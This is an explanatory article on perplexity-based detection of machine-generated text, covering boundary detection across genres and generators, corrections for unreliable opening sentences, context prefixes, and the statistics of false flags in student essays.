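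*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes Phi-1, an earlier model in the same series, which learned from 6 billion tokens of code and about 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Phi-1 has the same architecture as Phi-1.5 but was little more accurate than GPT-2 on RoFT-chatgpt. The mean squared error of its boosted trees on the genres they were trained on was between 8.5 and 10.8, depending on which genre was left out, compared with 7.0 to 8.5 for GPT-2 and 3.0 to 5.6 for Phi-1.5. Training on some text from GPT-3.5 was evidently not enough, and the improvement came from the 20 billion tokens of general prose added for Phi-1.5.

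Two details make the explanation less certain. Li and colleagues say they closely followed the method used for Phi-1, but their description of the 20 billion new tokens does not name the model that wrote them. GPT-3.5 is likely but not confirmed. GPT-2's squared errors are also identical in both versions of the study, and the first version used only sentence means. Adding the standard deviations may therefore account for some of Phi-1.5's lead over GPT-2 on that measure, though not for its lead over Phi-1.

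Li and colleagues also trained a model with the same architecture as Phi-1.5 on filtered web pages and code, with no synthetic text. If that model did only about as well as GPT-2 on RoFT-chatgpt, the training data would be the clear cause of Phi-1.5's advantage. Kushnareva and colleagues did not test it, but they suggest training a reference model on synthetic text from many generators. For a teacher, the result means that the best reference model for detecting one chatbot's text may be one trained on text from that chatbot. It might have no such advantage against a chatbot from another company.

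### New genres

A classifier may learn features of the genres it was trained on instead of a general sign of generated text. To check this, Kushnareva and colleagues trained each classifier on three genres of RoFT-chatgpt and tested it on the fourth. The table shows exact accuracy on the unseen genre. For RoBERTa, it shows the version that transferred better overall. The last column is for GigaCheck, a later detector that combines a fine-tuned Mistral-7B with a network originally designed to find objects in images (Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues, *GigaCheck*, 2024).

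| Unseen genre | Most common answer | Sentence lengths | Phi-1.5 perplexity | RoBERTa | GigaCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 15.4% | 11.8% | 52.0% | 36.3% | 50% |
| Recipes | 13.0% | 15.5% | 24.1% | 14.8% | 33% |
| News | 15.9% | 18.4% | 45.7% | 38.0% | 55% |
| Stories | 17.7% | 15.8% | 56.1% | 36.1% | 64% |

When speeches were held out of training, the classifier based on Phi-1.5's perplexity was almost as accurate on them as on the genres it had trained on (52.5%). When stories were held out instead, it was more accurate on them than on its training genres (48.7%). RoBERTa lost about half of its accuracy on average in new genres, and a classifier based on sentence length did only about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The perplexity classifier must therefore be using more than sentence length.

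Simple features from an unchanged reference model thus transferred better than a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa, but not better than every fine-tuned model. GigaCheck, which is also fine-tuned, was more accurate than Phi-1.5 on three of the four unseen genres and slightly less accurate on the fourth. It reached 68% when it trained on all four. GigaCheck is also much larger than RoBERTa, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to the method.

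Nearly every method failed on recipes. Human recipes are full of stock instructions, such as "Preheat oven to 350 degrees", which probably leave less room for perplexity to fall. Their steps are often short, which makes the scores noisy. The first "sentence" is the title and ingredient list, which is little like the opening of a speech or story. The classifiers also seem to do poorly on recipes even after training on them. Phi-1.5's accuracy on its training genres was 60.4% when recipes were the genre left out, and between 48.7% and 52.5% when they were included.

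Sentence length shows the opposite pattern. Its accuracy on the training genres was 21.1% when they excluded recipes and between 28.1% and 32.3% when they included them. One reason may be that Dugan and colleagues treated each step of a human recipe as one sentence, even if it contained several. If the program split ChatGPT's continuations at every full stop, a change in length would reveal the boundary because of how the text was split, not how ChatGPT writes.

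People, by contrast, found generated recipes easier to spot than generated news or stories. A player can check each step against the ingredient list and will notice if the recipe calls for cream that isn't there. Dugan and colleagues report that players cited common-sense errors for 26% of recipes, compared with 10% of news articles and stories. Such an error may raise perplexity by introducing an unlikely word, which would make the generated text look more human.

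### New generators

The classifiers handled a change of generator worse than a change of genre. This test trained them on the original RoFT without one generator's texts, then measured how well they found the boundaries in those texts. The "training generators" column gives Phi-1.5's accuracy on new texts from the generators it had trained on. The other columns are for the generator left out.

| Generator left out | Phi-1.5, training generators | Phi-1.5 | RoBERTa | People |
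|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 26.0% | 27.0% | 40.9% | 17.2% |
| CTRL with politics label | 30.8% | 23.9% | 59.1% | 21.6% |
| CTRL without label | 30.3% | 19.2% | 60.6% | 23.9% |
| GPT-3.5 (davinci) | 30.5% | 15.3% | 19.7% | 14.1% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on recipes | 34.7% | 12.9% | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| Small GPT-2 | 31.5% | 12.2% | 8.8% | 22.5% |

With Phi-1.5 as the reference model, the perplexity classifier transferred well only to GPT-2 XL, and RoBERTa was more accurate on every generator except the small GPT-2. Kushnareva and colleagues say the perplexity classifier transfers well to very large models, including davinci. The results with GPT-2 as the reference model give this some support, since accuracy dropped only from 23.8% to 19.8%, but with Phi-1.5 accuracy halved.

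Generators differ in how far perplexity falls, so a rule tuned to one can misjudge another. The researchers found that the perplexity of the last sentence varied widely between generators, and they suggest that the scores need to be normalised in some way. Part of the failure on the small GPT-2 may simply be due to its boundaries falling at different places in the text than most other generators' do. A classifier that has learned which positions are common would make more errors on its text, however well perplexity worked.

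RoFT also contains a few texts with no generated sentences, in which one news article abruptly turns into another. People found 46% of these changes, more than twice their usual rate, because they noticed the new topic. The classifier using GPT-2's perplexity found 6%. Perplexity mainly measures how predictable the wording is, and since humans wrote both halves, there is no lasting fall for the classifier to detect.

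All of these generators are older than ChatGPT, and no test here covers training on ChatGPT's text and then finding boundaries in a later chat model's text. A teacher who used the published classifier on an essay partly written by a 2026 model would be relying on the kind of transfer that worked worst.

### False falls in human stories

Perplexity can fall after a plot twist in a human story, and this fall can look like the start of generated text. A new character or an unexpected event is hard to predict, so perplexity rises. It then falls because the reference model can use the new information to predict the sentences about its consequences. Kushnareva and colleagues found that human stories often have two or three such peaks.

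Suppose a story written entirely by a person has log-perplexities of 3.9, 3.2, 3.0, 4.0, 2.9, 2.8, 3.1, 3.8, 2.9 and 2.8, with plot turns at the fourth and eighth sentences. Under the earlier simplified rule, a boundary after the fourth sentence scores 1.2, only slightly less than the 1.3 for the real boundary in the earlier example. A program that reported every fall of this size would wrongly label part of this story as generated.

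Perplexity then rises again at the second turn in the human story but stays low in the generated text. Boosted trees and logistic regression receive the scores of all ten sentences, so they can use a later peak as evidence against an earlier boundary. A human story whose only surprise comes in the middle has no later peak, so its scores would follow the same pattern as those of a mixed document.

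The standard deviation may also help, as Kushnareva and colleagues suggest. A likely reason is that human writing contains an occasional very improbable word even in calm passages, while sampling limits and chat training make such words rare in generated text. After a plot turn, the mean would fall but the spread would stay fairly high, whereas both would fall at a boundary. Phi-1.5's accuracy of 56.1% on stories it had not trained on suggests that false falls are manageable in ten-sentence texts, but a fifty-sentence essay has many more places for one to occur.

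A real boundary can also be hard to detect. In one text from RoFT-chatgpt, a human wrote only the first sentence, in which a father tells his son that he loves him, and ChatGPT wrote the other nine. The perplexity classifier placed the start of the generated text at the fifth sentence, three sentences too late.

The second and third sentences are short lines of dialogue, so each mean is calculated from only a few tokens. The fourth begins with a misplaced quotation mark, one of the splitting errors described earlier. Longer narration begins with the fifth sentence, in which father and son have started working on a relationship that "had been strained for years". The rest of the story consists largely of familiar phrases about tears, hugs and unconditional love. The classifier was probably detecting this change from broken-up dialogue to smooth narration.

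The detector had only one human-written sentence for comparison. One sentence is too little to show how predictable the person's writing usually is, and this one came at the start of the text, where perplexity is high regardless of who wrote it.

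## Why the first sentences are unreliable, and what corrects for it

Kushnareva and colleagues plotted sentence perplexity under Phi-1.5 by position in RoFT-chatgpt. The first couple of sentences had high perplexity in all the texts, and the average fell towards the end. The researchers think the first words probably have too short a prefix for a stable calculation, but they did not test this.

These texts can't show how much of the decline in perplexity comes from the longer prefix. A person wrote every first sentence, so the high perplexity there may partly reflect human authorship. By the sixth sentence, ChatGPT has taken over in about half of the texts, so the overall average would decline even if prefix length made no difference. The texts written entirely by people, about one in seven of the collection, would give a cleaner comparison.

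### Three causes of high early scores

GPT-2 scores an essay without being given the assignment. At the first token, the text could still be a recipe, a match report or a contract, so the model spreads its probability over words that suit all of them. Each sentence narrows down the topic, genre and style, which makes later words easier to predict.

We can roughly estimate this effect from the two perplexities in the Hugging Face guide, 16.44 and 19.44. Overlapping the windows gives a longer prefix only to the half of the tokens that come soonest after a cut, so the whole difference of 0.17 nats per token comes from that half. Without the extra prefix, the perplexity of those tokens is about 40% higher. The way people write openings can't explain this, because nearly all the windows start at arbitrary points in the articles. The increase is probably much larger for the first few dozen tokens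 after a cut than for the five-hundredth.

Openings also introduce more new content. The first sentence of a news story usually names the people, the place and the event, and later sentences refer back to them. Those names would be hard to predict even for a model that knew the topic, so a longer prefix can't remove what they add to the score. The peaks at plot twists are similar, although the prefix there is already several sentences long.

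Short sentences add noise because their averages rest on few tokens. This noise raises average perplexity, though not average log-perplexity, because the exponential magnifies upward errors more than downward ones. If the errors in log-perplexity follow a bell curve with the earlier standard error of 0.9 for a five-token sentence, average perplexity comes out 1.5 times too high. For twenty tokens the factor is 1.1. This bias matters for openings only where they are shorter than the sentences that follow, and averaging log-perplexities instead of perplexities removes it.

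Researchers knew about the effect of length before ChatGPT existed. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used a large version of GPT-2 to score 2,786 texts of 3 to 481 tokens from good Wikipedia articles. Most texts with fewer than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000. Perplexity fell as texts grew longer and became fairly stable above 100 tokens, or about five sentences. All three causes probably contributed, and some of the shortest texts may be headings, which are a different kind of writing.

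### A fall that is not a boundary

The decline in perplexity at the start of a document can look just like a change of author. In the invented example below, the second column gives the position baseline, which is the average log-perplexity of human sentences at each position in a document. A person wrote the first two sentences of the mixed document, and a chat model wrote the rest. A chat model wrote all of the last document.

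| Sentence | Position baseline | Mixed document | Difference from baseline | Generated document | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 | 3.8 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 | 3.0 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.8 | −0.6 | 2.8 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 2.7 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 2.7 | −0.6 |

The mixed document's log-perplexity falls by 0.8 between sentences 1 and 2 and again between sentences 2 and 3. Only the second fall marks a change of author. After the program subtracts the baseline, the first fall disappears and only a drop of 0.6 remains, at the true boundary.

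The generated document shows why machine writing can look human at first. Suppose a teacher sets a threshold of 3.1, halfway between the human and generated scores for the third sentence. The generated opening scores 3.8, above the threshold, and the next sentence scores 3.0, below it, so the teacher would wrongly conclude that a student wrote one sentence and then used a chatbot. The differences from the baseline are the same in every row, so they don't suggest a boundary.

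Position also distorts comparisons between whole texts of different lengths. Suppose all sentences have the same number of tokens. A human text with only the first two sentences averages 4.0, which is a perplexity of 55, while a human text of 25 sentences that stays at 3.3 after the fifth has a perplexity of 29. A generated text of two sentences has a perplexity of 30, slightly higher than the long human text, so a threshold set on full-length essays would miss many short generated answers.

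To compute a baseline, the teacher needs essays that people certainly wrote, preferably for similar assignments. News stories, recipes and personal essays open differently, so one baseline won't suit them all. The number of essays matters less, because if human scores at one position have a standard deviation of 0.7, the average of 50 essays has a standard error of about 0.1.

Human openings probably vary more than later sentences, so the same difference from the baseline means less at the start. Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of human scores at position $k$ corrects for this:

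$$z_k = \frac{\ell_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the sentence's log-perplexity and $\mu_k$ is the baseline. Suppose $\sigma_k$ is 0.9 for first sentences and 0.6 for fifth sentences. A score 0.6 below the baseline then has a $z$ of −0.67 for a first sentence and −1 for a fifth. If human scores follow a bell curve, about 25% of human first sentences score at least that low, compared with 16% of fifth sentences.

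Sentence number is a crude measure of how much text came before. If an essay opens with "Museums close.", its second sentence has almost as little text before it as the first. A baseline that used the number of preceding tokens would handle such cases better, though it would no longer account for the special role of an opening sentence.

Subtracting one baseline from every text helps people who read a graph or apply a simple rule, but it would not help a classifier like those in the boundary study. Logistic regression already learns a constant for each possible boundary, which absorbs any fixed difference between positions, and decision trees use a separate cut-off for each position. The correction could help a classifier if each genre had its own baseline.

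A baseline keeps every token, so a short text loses no data. But it removes only the average effect of position. A two-sentence answer still has two noisy scores and no later sentences to compare them with.

### Scoring every sentence as an opening

Someone who pastes sentences one at a time into a perplexity calculator turns each into a first sentence, which can raise its score, as the museum example showed. Wang and colleagues give a real example with two consecutive sentences about the Roman emperor Nero, the first on his popular rulings and the second on his wish to be liked. Scored separately, they have perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9. Scored together, they have a perplexity of 60.6, compared with about 107 if context made no difference. Assuming the first sentence scores the same in both cases, the second falls from 187.9 to about 40 when GPT-2 has the first as its prefix. Wang and colleagues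 chose this pair to illustrate the problem, so the usual effect may be smaller.

A compromise is to score every sentence with the same amount of preceding text, such as 50 tokens. The scores of all but the first few sentences then no longer depend on their position in the document. This requires a separate run for each sentence, and the opening sentences still have too little text before them.

### How scores settle as a text goes on

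Two studies from 2026 measured how much token scores vary at different points in a text. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-2 as the reference model and compared the scores of neighbouring tokens. The differences were largest at the beginning, then shrank and levelled off. The researchers call this "initial instability" and found it in essays, news, a mixed benchmark and Chinese texts.

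The high scores may themselves cause part of this instability, since tokens with a high average surprisal can differ more from their neighbours. The measurements therefore support the idea that openings score differently, but they don't separate the effect of higher scores from that of greater noise.

Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. They analyse a transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-2 and ChatGPT, reduced to one layer with one attention head. An attention head computes how much weight to give each earlier token when the model predicts the next one. Under certain assumptions, these weights can change a lot between the first few tokens but only a little later on. A follow-up, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection*, extends the argument from attention weights to the token scores. If $d_t$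 is the score at position $t$, the result has the form

$$|d_{t+1}-d_t| \le \frac{K_t}{t+1}$$

where $K_t$ depends on the model's parameters and the text. For a fixed $K_t$, the limit is ten times as large at $t=9$ as at $t=99$.

This is an upper limit, so it allows large early changes but does not show that they must happen. The follow-up acknowledges that the theory does not precisely describe full models, and even the small GPT-2 has twelve layers with twelve heads each. The theory also assumes that each new token closely matches the output of the attention step, a condition on text the model itself produces. Wu and colleagues say this condition does not constrain human writing, yet human texts in their tests behave similarly. A more likely shared cause is that the reference model's prefix grows in both human and generated texts.

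The formula also predicts a much larger effect than the one measured. If changes between tokens followed the limit with a fixed $K_t$, they would be more than 80% smaller in the second half of a 200-token text than in the first.

Sun and colleagues measured how much log-probability changes from one token to the next in more than 120,000 texts from EvoBench and MAGE, again with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model. On EvoBench, the average change was 27.1% smaller in the second half of generated texts than in the first, compared with 9.6% smaller in human texts. On MAGE, the reductions were 16.7% for generated texts and 7.5% for human texts. Sun and colleagues call this pattern late-stage volatility decay.

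They also report that the second-half change on EvoBench was 1.03 nats, or 32%, lower in generated text than in human text. This difference and the two reductions together give approximate values for each half.

| EvoBench texts | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Generated | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The gap between human and generated text grows from about 0.6 to 1.0. The first half of a generated text, at 3.0, is almost as uneven as the second half of a human one, at 3.2, so a detector that ignores position could easily confuse them. Generated text also becomes much steadier as it goes on, so a method that looks for a fall in the spread of surprisals could wrongly find a boundary in a document that a chat model wrote from start to finish.

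Sun and colleagues explain the decay by saying that the generator's predictions become more certain as the text grows, while people keep adding unexpected words. But the reference model also gains context as the text grows, and the 9.6% reduction in human text roughly indicates how much that contributes. These figures all describe variation between tokens, so the average surprisal, and therefore the perplexity, may not fall by the same proportion.

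### Giving less weight to early tokens

Wu and colleagues correct for initial instability by giving the token at position $t$ a weight of

$$\beta(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-t_0)}}$$

The researchers set $t_0$ to 30 by default. The weight is 0.007 at token 25, 0.5 at token 30 and 0.993 at token 35, so the formula practically deletes the first 30 tokens, or one to two sentences. They recommend a $t_0$ between 20 and 30. Detection improved as they raised $t_0$, then levelled off or got worse, probably because larger values also removed useful scores.

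They combined this weighting with a smoothing step that moves each token's score closer to its neighbours' scores. For plain likelihood on essays, the combination raised the average AUROC only from 0.962 to 0.978, but it raised the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate from 52.4% to 77.9%. On DetectRL, a benchmark of abstracts, news, stories and reviews, the AUROC rose from 0.722 to 0.808. When they removed one component at a time, they found that the position weights contributed most of the gain for plain likelihood. This is good evidence that early tokens weaken a perplexity detector, at least on texts long enough to lose 30 tokens.

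Wu and colleagues also tested texts cut to 50 words, where Fast-DetectGPT and DNA-GPT gained 5.4 and 3.0 percentage points on average. Both detectors compare a text with model-generated versions. In the tests with one component removed, Fast-DetectGPT and similar methods gained mainly from the smoothing. The 50-word results therefore don't show that ignoring early tokens helps a perplexity detector on short answers. Fifty words are about 65 tokens, so a $t_0$ of 30 would remove almost half the evidence.

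A program that uses such weights to compute perplexity should divide the sum of the weighted surprisals by the sum of the weights. If it divides by the total number of tokens instead, each ignored token counts as if GPT-2 had predicted it perfectly, and short texts will look generated.

Sun and colleagues go further and use only the second half of each text. Their detector combines two measures of how much surprisal varies between nearby tokens. The table shows its AUROC for different parts of the text.

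| Part used | EvoBench | MAGE |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.636 | 0.680 |
| Whole text | 0.770 | 0.705 |
| From token 25 onwards | 0.819 | 0.665 |
| Second half | 0.834 | 0.716 |

On EvoBench, leaving out roughly the first 25 tokens brings about three quarters of the improvement from leaving out the first half, so much of the problem there seems to lie in the opening sentence or two. On MAGE, leaving out the same number of tokens makes the detector worse than using the whole text. Sun and colleagues note that a fixed cut can leave too little of a short text, whereas a cut at the midpoint adjusts to its length. Cutting too much also makes detection worse. On MAGE, using only the last tenth of each text lowers the AUROC to 0.630.

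The method works poorly on short texts even with a cut at the midpoint. On EvoBench, the AUROC was above 0.82 for groups of texts that averaged more than 150 tokens, and nearly all the groups that scored below 0.70 averaged fewer than 100. The gain may also be smaller for perplexity, because the human and generated curves in this study differ more clearly in how log-probability varies than in its level.

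DNA-GPT uses the first half of a text as context instead of discarding it. A language model continues the first half several times, and the detector compares these continuations with the real second half. In Wu and colleagues' tests with GPT-2, DNA-GPT had a lower average AUROC than plain likelihood on the whole text, with 0.953 against 0.962 on essays and 0.678 against 0.722 on DetectRL.

Dropping tokens makes the average over the remaining tokens less precise. The next table gives the standard error of log-perplexity if surprisals are independent and have a standard deviation of 2, as in the earlier estimates.

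| Text length | All tokens | Without the first 30 | Second half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 100 tokens | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 300 tokens | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Ignoring the first 30 tokens of a 300-token answer barely increases the error. For a 50-token answer, it increases the error by 60%, to 0.45, which is more than the whole gap between human and generated text in some collections. The increase is somewhat smaller if the early tokens are noisier than the rest.

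These methods work better for judging a whole text than for finding where generated text begins. A program that ignores the first 30 tokens can't find that point if a student wrote only the first sentence and a chatbot wrote the rest. A program that scores only the second half will miss the generated text if a chatbot wrote the first half and a student wrote the second.

### Supplying the missing context

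A program can put other text in front of the document instead of discarding the opening. It runs GPT-2 on the combined text and keeps only the surprisals of the document's own tokens. Every sentence then has a prefix, and the program discards no evidence, which makes this approach attractive for short answers.

A teacher can most naturally add the real prompt, by placing the assignment before each essay so that GPT-2 has words such as "museum" and "Lisbon" in its prefix from the start. The teacher must also place the assignment before the human essays used to set a threshold, because it will probably lower their scores too.

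Adding the prompt does not recreate all the context the writer had, since the teacher rarely knows what else a student told the chatbot. The opening also still contains content that is not in the prompt. The prompt makes both human and generated essays easier to predict, so the gap between them could grow or shrink. Researchers could test this directly on HC3 by scoring the first sentences of its answers with and without the question and comparing the AUROCs.

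When the prompt is unknown, Kushnareva and colleagues suggest having a model such as GPT-3.5 generate a new prefix. They did not test whether this would make boundary detection more reliable, and left the idea for further research.

To write a suitable prefix, the chat model needs some information about the topic. If it receives the whole document, it may repeat names and phrases from it, which GPT-2 can then easily predict when they appear in the document. When Wang and colleagues added a second copy of each text's last ten tokens, perplexity rose in only 2.4% of the texts. A generated prefix could therefore make a person's opening look machine-written just by sharing its vocabulary. Giving the chat model only a title or a general topic would reduce this risk.

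In the earlier experiment by Yang, Li and Holtzman, a few chatbot-style words were enough to narrow a plain model's later predictions. If GPT-2 reacts in the same way, a chatbot-style prefix could make a chatbot's opening more predictable and leave a person's opening surprising. That would help detection, though perhaps more for the chatbot that wrote the prefix than for others. A generated prefix also changes from one attempt to the next, so the program would have to average over several, with a separate run for each. A fixed passage of human writing in the right genre would avoid this variation but would not supply the topic.

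*Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (Sun and Cai, 2026) includes tests of whether a model saw a given text during training. ReCaLL, a method that uses an external prefix, had AUROCs between 0.765 and 0.871 with five models, while average surprisal alone had AUROCs between 0.531 and 0.647. An added prefix can thus bring out information that the ordinary score misses, but these tests concern training data, not authorship.

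### Comparing a token with and without context

A rare name has a high surprisal almost anywhere, while "the" usually has a low one. Sun and Cai separate a word's general rarity from the help that context gives. For a token $x_t$ with a prefix $c$, they compute the context contrast

$$\delta = \log p(x_t \mid c) - \log p(x_t \mid \text{start})$$

where "start" means that the model has only the marker for the beginning of a text. Suppose "June" has a surprisal of 2.1 in its sentence and 9.0 with no context. Its contrast is 6.9, which means that the prefix made the word about 1,000 times as probable.

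A detector that uses the contrast would still need to compare each token with others at a similar position, because the contrast alone does not correct for an unreliable opening. The first token has no context, so its contrast is zero, and the next few tokens have little context. Average contrast should therefore tend to rise as a text goes on, just as surprisal tends to fall.

Sun and Cai do this with a logistic regression. They score each token many times, with prefixes ranging from a single token to all the preceding text. For each prefix they record the log-probability, the contrast and three related quantities. The regression learns how to weight these values according to the length of the prefix and the token's position in the document.

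The test used 600 human passages and 600 matching ones from GPT-4o, covering stories, news, essays and reviews. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the reference, scores from the full prefix gave an AUROC of 0.937, and scores from shorter prefixes gave 0.988. Plain likelihood, which needs no training, gave 0.777 with the same model.

The "shorter" group contains many scores for each token, and some use most of the available text. For the 200th token, the longest prefix in the group has about 158 tokens. The classifier thus has much more information than it gets from the full prefix alone, including how a token's probability changes as context is added, so these results do not mean that less context gives a better score. When Sun and Cai added their measures one group at a time, the largest gain for generated text came from comparing each token's score with the scores expected under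 the model at that point, rather than from the contrast with no context.

The method needs far more computation than an ordinary perplexity score. A 200-token text has 19,900 combinations of a token and a preceding stretch of text, and covering them all takes about 200 runs of the reference model instead of one. Sun and Cai suggest that using only a selection of the preceding stretches might reduce the computation.

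The method also requires a small number of labelled human and generated texts. With 100, its median AUROC was 0.956, compared with 0.860 for a classifier that used only the full prefix. The training and test passages came from the same four kinds of writing, and most of the generated ones were about 150 words long before trimming. Sun and Cai leave finding generated passages within a document to future work, so their results do not show how well the method would judge a single opening sentence.

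## Reaching a verdict from noisy sentence scores

A single sentence rarely contains enough evidence to show who wrote it, and testing every sentence of an essay separately makes at least one false accusation likely. Most methods therefore combine evidence from the whole document or from runs of neighbouring sentences.

### How much one sentence can show

On HC3, the classifier that uses GLTR's token ranks had an F1 score more than a quarter lower for single sentences than for whole answers. Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa on the same answers and trained both classifiers on a mixture of answers and sentences. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

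| Training texts | Ranks, whole answers | Ranks, sentences | RoBERTa, whole answers | RoBERTa, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers | 98.3 | 71.6 | 99.8 | 81.9 |
| Sentences | 86.3 | 88.2 | 99.4 | 98.4 |
| Both | 96.0 | 86.5 | 99.4 | 98.3 |

Training on both kinds of text removes most of the drop in performance caused by a change in length, but the rank classifier still does about ten points worse on sentences. RoBERTa scores 98.4%, which shows that the words of a sentence can reveal more than their predictability does. This may be partly because the human answers in HC3 contain so much slang.

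Much of the difficulty comes from sampling noise. The mean surprisal of $n$ independent tokens has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single token's surprisal, so halving the error takes four times as many tokens.

Neighbouring tokens are not independent, however. The later pieces of a split word are usually easy to predict from the first, and a stock phrase makes several tokens in a row predictable. If neighbouring tokens have a correlation of $\rho$, and the correlation fades geometrically with distance, then $n$ tokens carry about as much information as

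$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports a median correlation of only 0.061 in 18,705 generated texts, which would make twenty tokens worth about 18. In 15.8% of the texts the correlation was stronger than 0.3 in one direction or the other. At 0.3, twenty tokens are worth 11, and the standard error of their mean rises from 0.45 to 0.61. These measurements are for the entropy of the model's predictions, and surprisal may behave somewhat differently.

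All the tokens in a text also share a topic and an author, which matters more. The bell-curve estimate for ELI5 put the standard deviation of whole-answer scores at 0.43 nats. If an answer has about 200 tokens, independent token noise alone would produce a standard deviation of only 0.14 nats, so most of the spread must come from differences that persist throughout each text. The next table shows how often a threshold halfway between the human and generated averages would misclassify a text, given the ELI5 gap of 0.81 nats.

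| Tokens | Errors from token noise alone | Errors including differences between texts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 34% |
| 20 | 18% | 25% |
| 100 | 2% | 19% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 17% |

The last figure is close to the 16% of ELI5 answers that the best threshold actually misclassified. The verdict on a typical sentence would thus be wrong about one time in four. Longer texts help, but a longer sample won't prevent errors for a student whose writing is always predictable.

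### Using only the least predictable tokens

A detector can also try to get more information from each text by ignoring the routine words that people and machines share. In a 2026 study, Guo and colleagues found that human and generated text differ most at the least probable tokens, and they tested detectors that use only those tokens. Their program sorts a text's tokens by probability, keeps the lowest 15% and averages their log-probabilities.

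On text from GPT-Neo, this raised the AUROC of plain likelihood by 24.5 points on average, from about 0.67 to 0.92, and that of Fast-DetectGPT by 4.2 points. Keeping 15% of the tokens worked best. A smaller share leaves too few tokens, and a larger one includes the routine words again.

If the remaining tokens are as noisy as the discarded ones, discarding 85% of the tokens makes the standard error 2.6 times as large, so detection improves only if the gap grows by a larger factor. In the researchers' news test, the gap in the logarithm of token ranks was 3.5 times as large at low-probability positions as at high-probability ones.

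The full detector, called Uncertainty, also measures how widely the reference model spreads its predictions at the same positions. The table shows its AUROC on scientific abstracts written by recent models, with GPT-J as the reference model.

| Generator | Plain likelihood | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.730 | 0.932 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.781 | 0.903 |
| GLM-4.5-Flash | 0.747 | 0.954 |

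The selection does not help with every generator. In a test on Reddit posts, it lowered the AUROC of a variant of the detector on GPT-4 Turbo's text from 0.953 to 0.889. Paraphrasing also weakens the method. When GPT-5 paraphrased its own abstracts, Uncertainty's AUROC fell from 0.932 to 0.820.

The method looks unpromising for single sentences, because 15% of a twenty-token sentence is three tokens. The shortest texts Guo and colleagues tested had 50 words, and they warn that very short texts may give worse results.

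### Many sentences, many false flags

Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of 5% per sentence, and a student has written all twenty sentences of an essay. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

If a detector wrongly flags 5% of human-written sentences and its errors are independent, it has a 92% chance of flagging at least one sentence in a fifty-sentence essay written entirely by a person. One flagged sentence is therefore weak evidence that a student used a chatbot, even if the detector meets its stated error rate.

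Errors within one essay are probably not independent, since a student with a plain style will write many predictable sentences. The ELI5 estimates imply a correlation of about 0.45 between the scores of two twenty-token sentences in the same text. The chance of at least one flag then falls to roughly 36%. But the average number of false flags per essay is still one, so the flagged essays average nearly three each. Several flags in one essay may look like independent confirmation when they come from the same writing habit.

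The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With a limit of 0.25% per sentence, the chance of any false flag in twenty sentences is at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent. But by the same estimates, lowering the false positive rate per sentence from 5% to 0.25% reduces the share of generated sentences the detector catches from 38% to 7%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged sentences, which may suit an editor who plans to check each one by hand. A teacher who will accuse a student based on one sentence needs the stricter limit.

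### Looking for human edits in generated text

Evidence that is too weak in any single sentence can still be convincing in a whole document. Kashtan and Kipnis (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, developed a test for this situation. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject, is that a known generator wrote the entire document. The test therefore looks for a few human sentences in generated text. It works as follows:

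1. Collect many sentences from the generator and compute their log-perplexities under a reference model.
2. Score each sentence of the document on its own. Leave out sentences of about ten tokens or fewer, and use only the first 50 tokens of long ones.
3. Turn each score into a p-value, which is the share of the generator's sentences of the same length that score at least as high. A small p-value means that the sentence is unusually surprising for this generator.
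4. Sort the $n$ p-values from smallest to largest and combine them into one number, the Higher Criticism score.
5. If that number is above a level that only 5% of fully generated documents reach, reject the null hypothesis and list the sentences that contributed most.

With $p_{(j)}$ as the $j$-th smallest p-value, the Higher Criticism score is

$$\text{HC} = \max_{1\le j\le n/4}\; \frac{j - n\,p_{(j)}}{\sqrt{j\,(1-j/n)}}$$

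In a fully generated document, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 3% of them should be 0.03 or lower. The formula measures how far the number of small p-values exceeds the expected number. Suppose 8 of a document's 60 sentences have p-values of 0.03 or lower, when about two would be expected by chance. If the eighth smallest is exactly 0.03, the formula gives 2.35 for $j=8$. The 5% level for documents of this length is about 2.1, so the test rejects the null hypothesis. If the smallest p-value is 0.004, the Bonferroni correction multiplies it by 60 to get 0.24, which is not significant.

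Kashtan and Kipnis first inserted human sentences into Wikipedia introductions, news articles and scientific abstracts that GPT-3.5-turbo or an older GPT-3 model had generated on the same topics. The test had some power when only 10% of the sentences in a 50-sentence document were human, and its power generally grew with document length and the share of human sentences. On longer Wikipedia-style articles, it was more accurate than both the smallest p-value alone and a classifier trained on numerical summaries of the articles' content.

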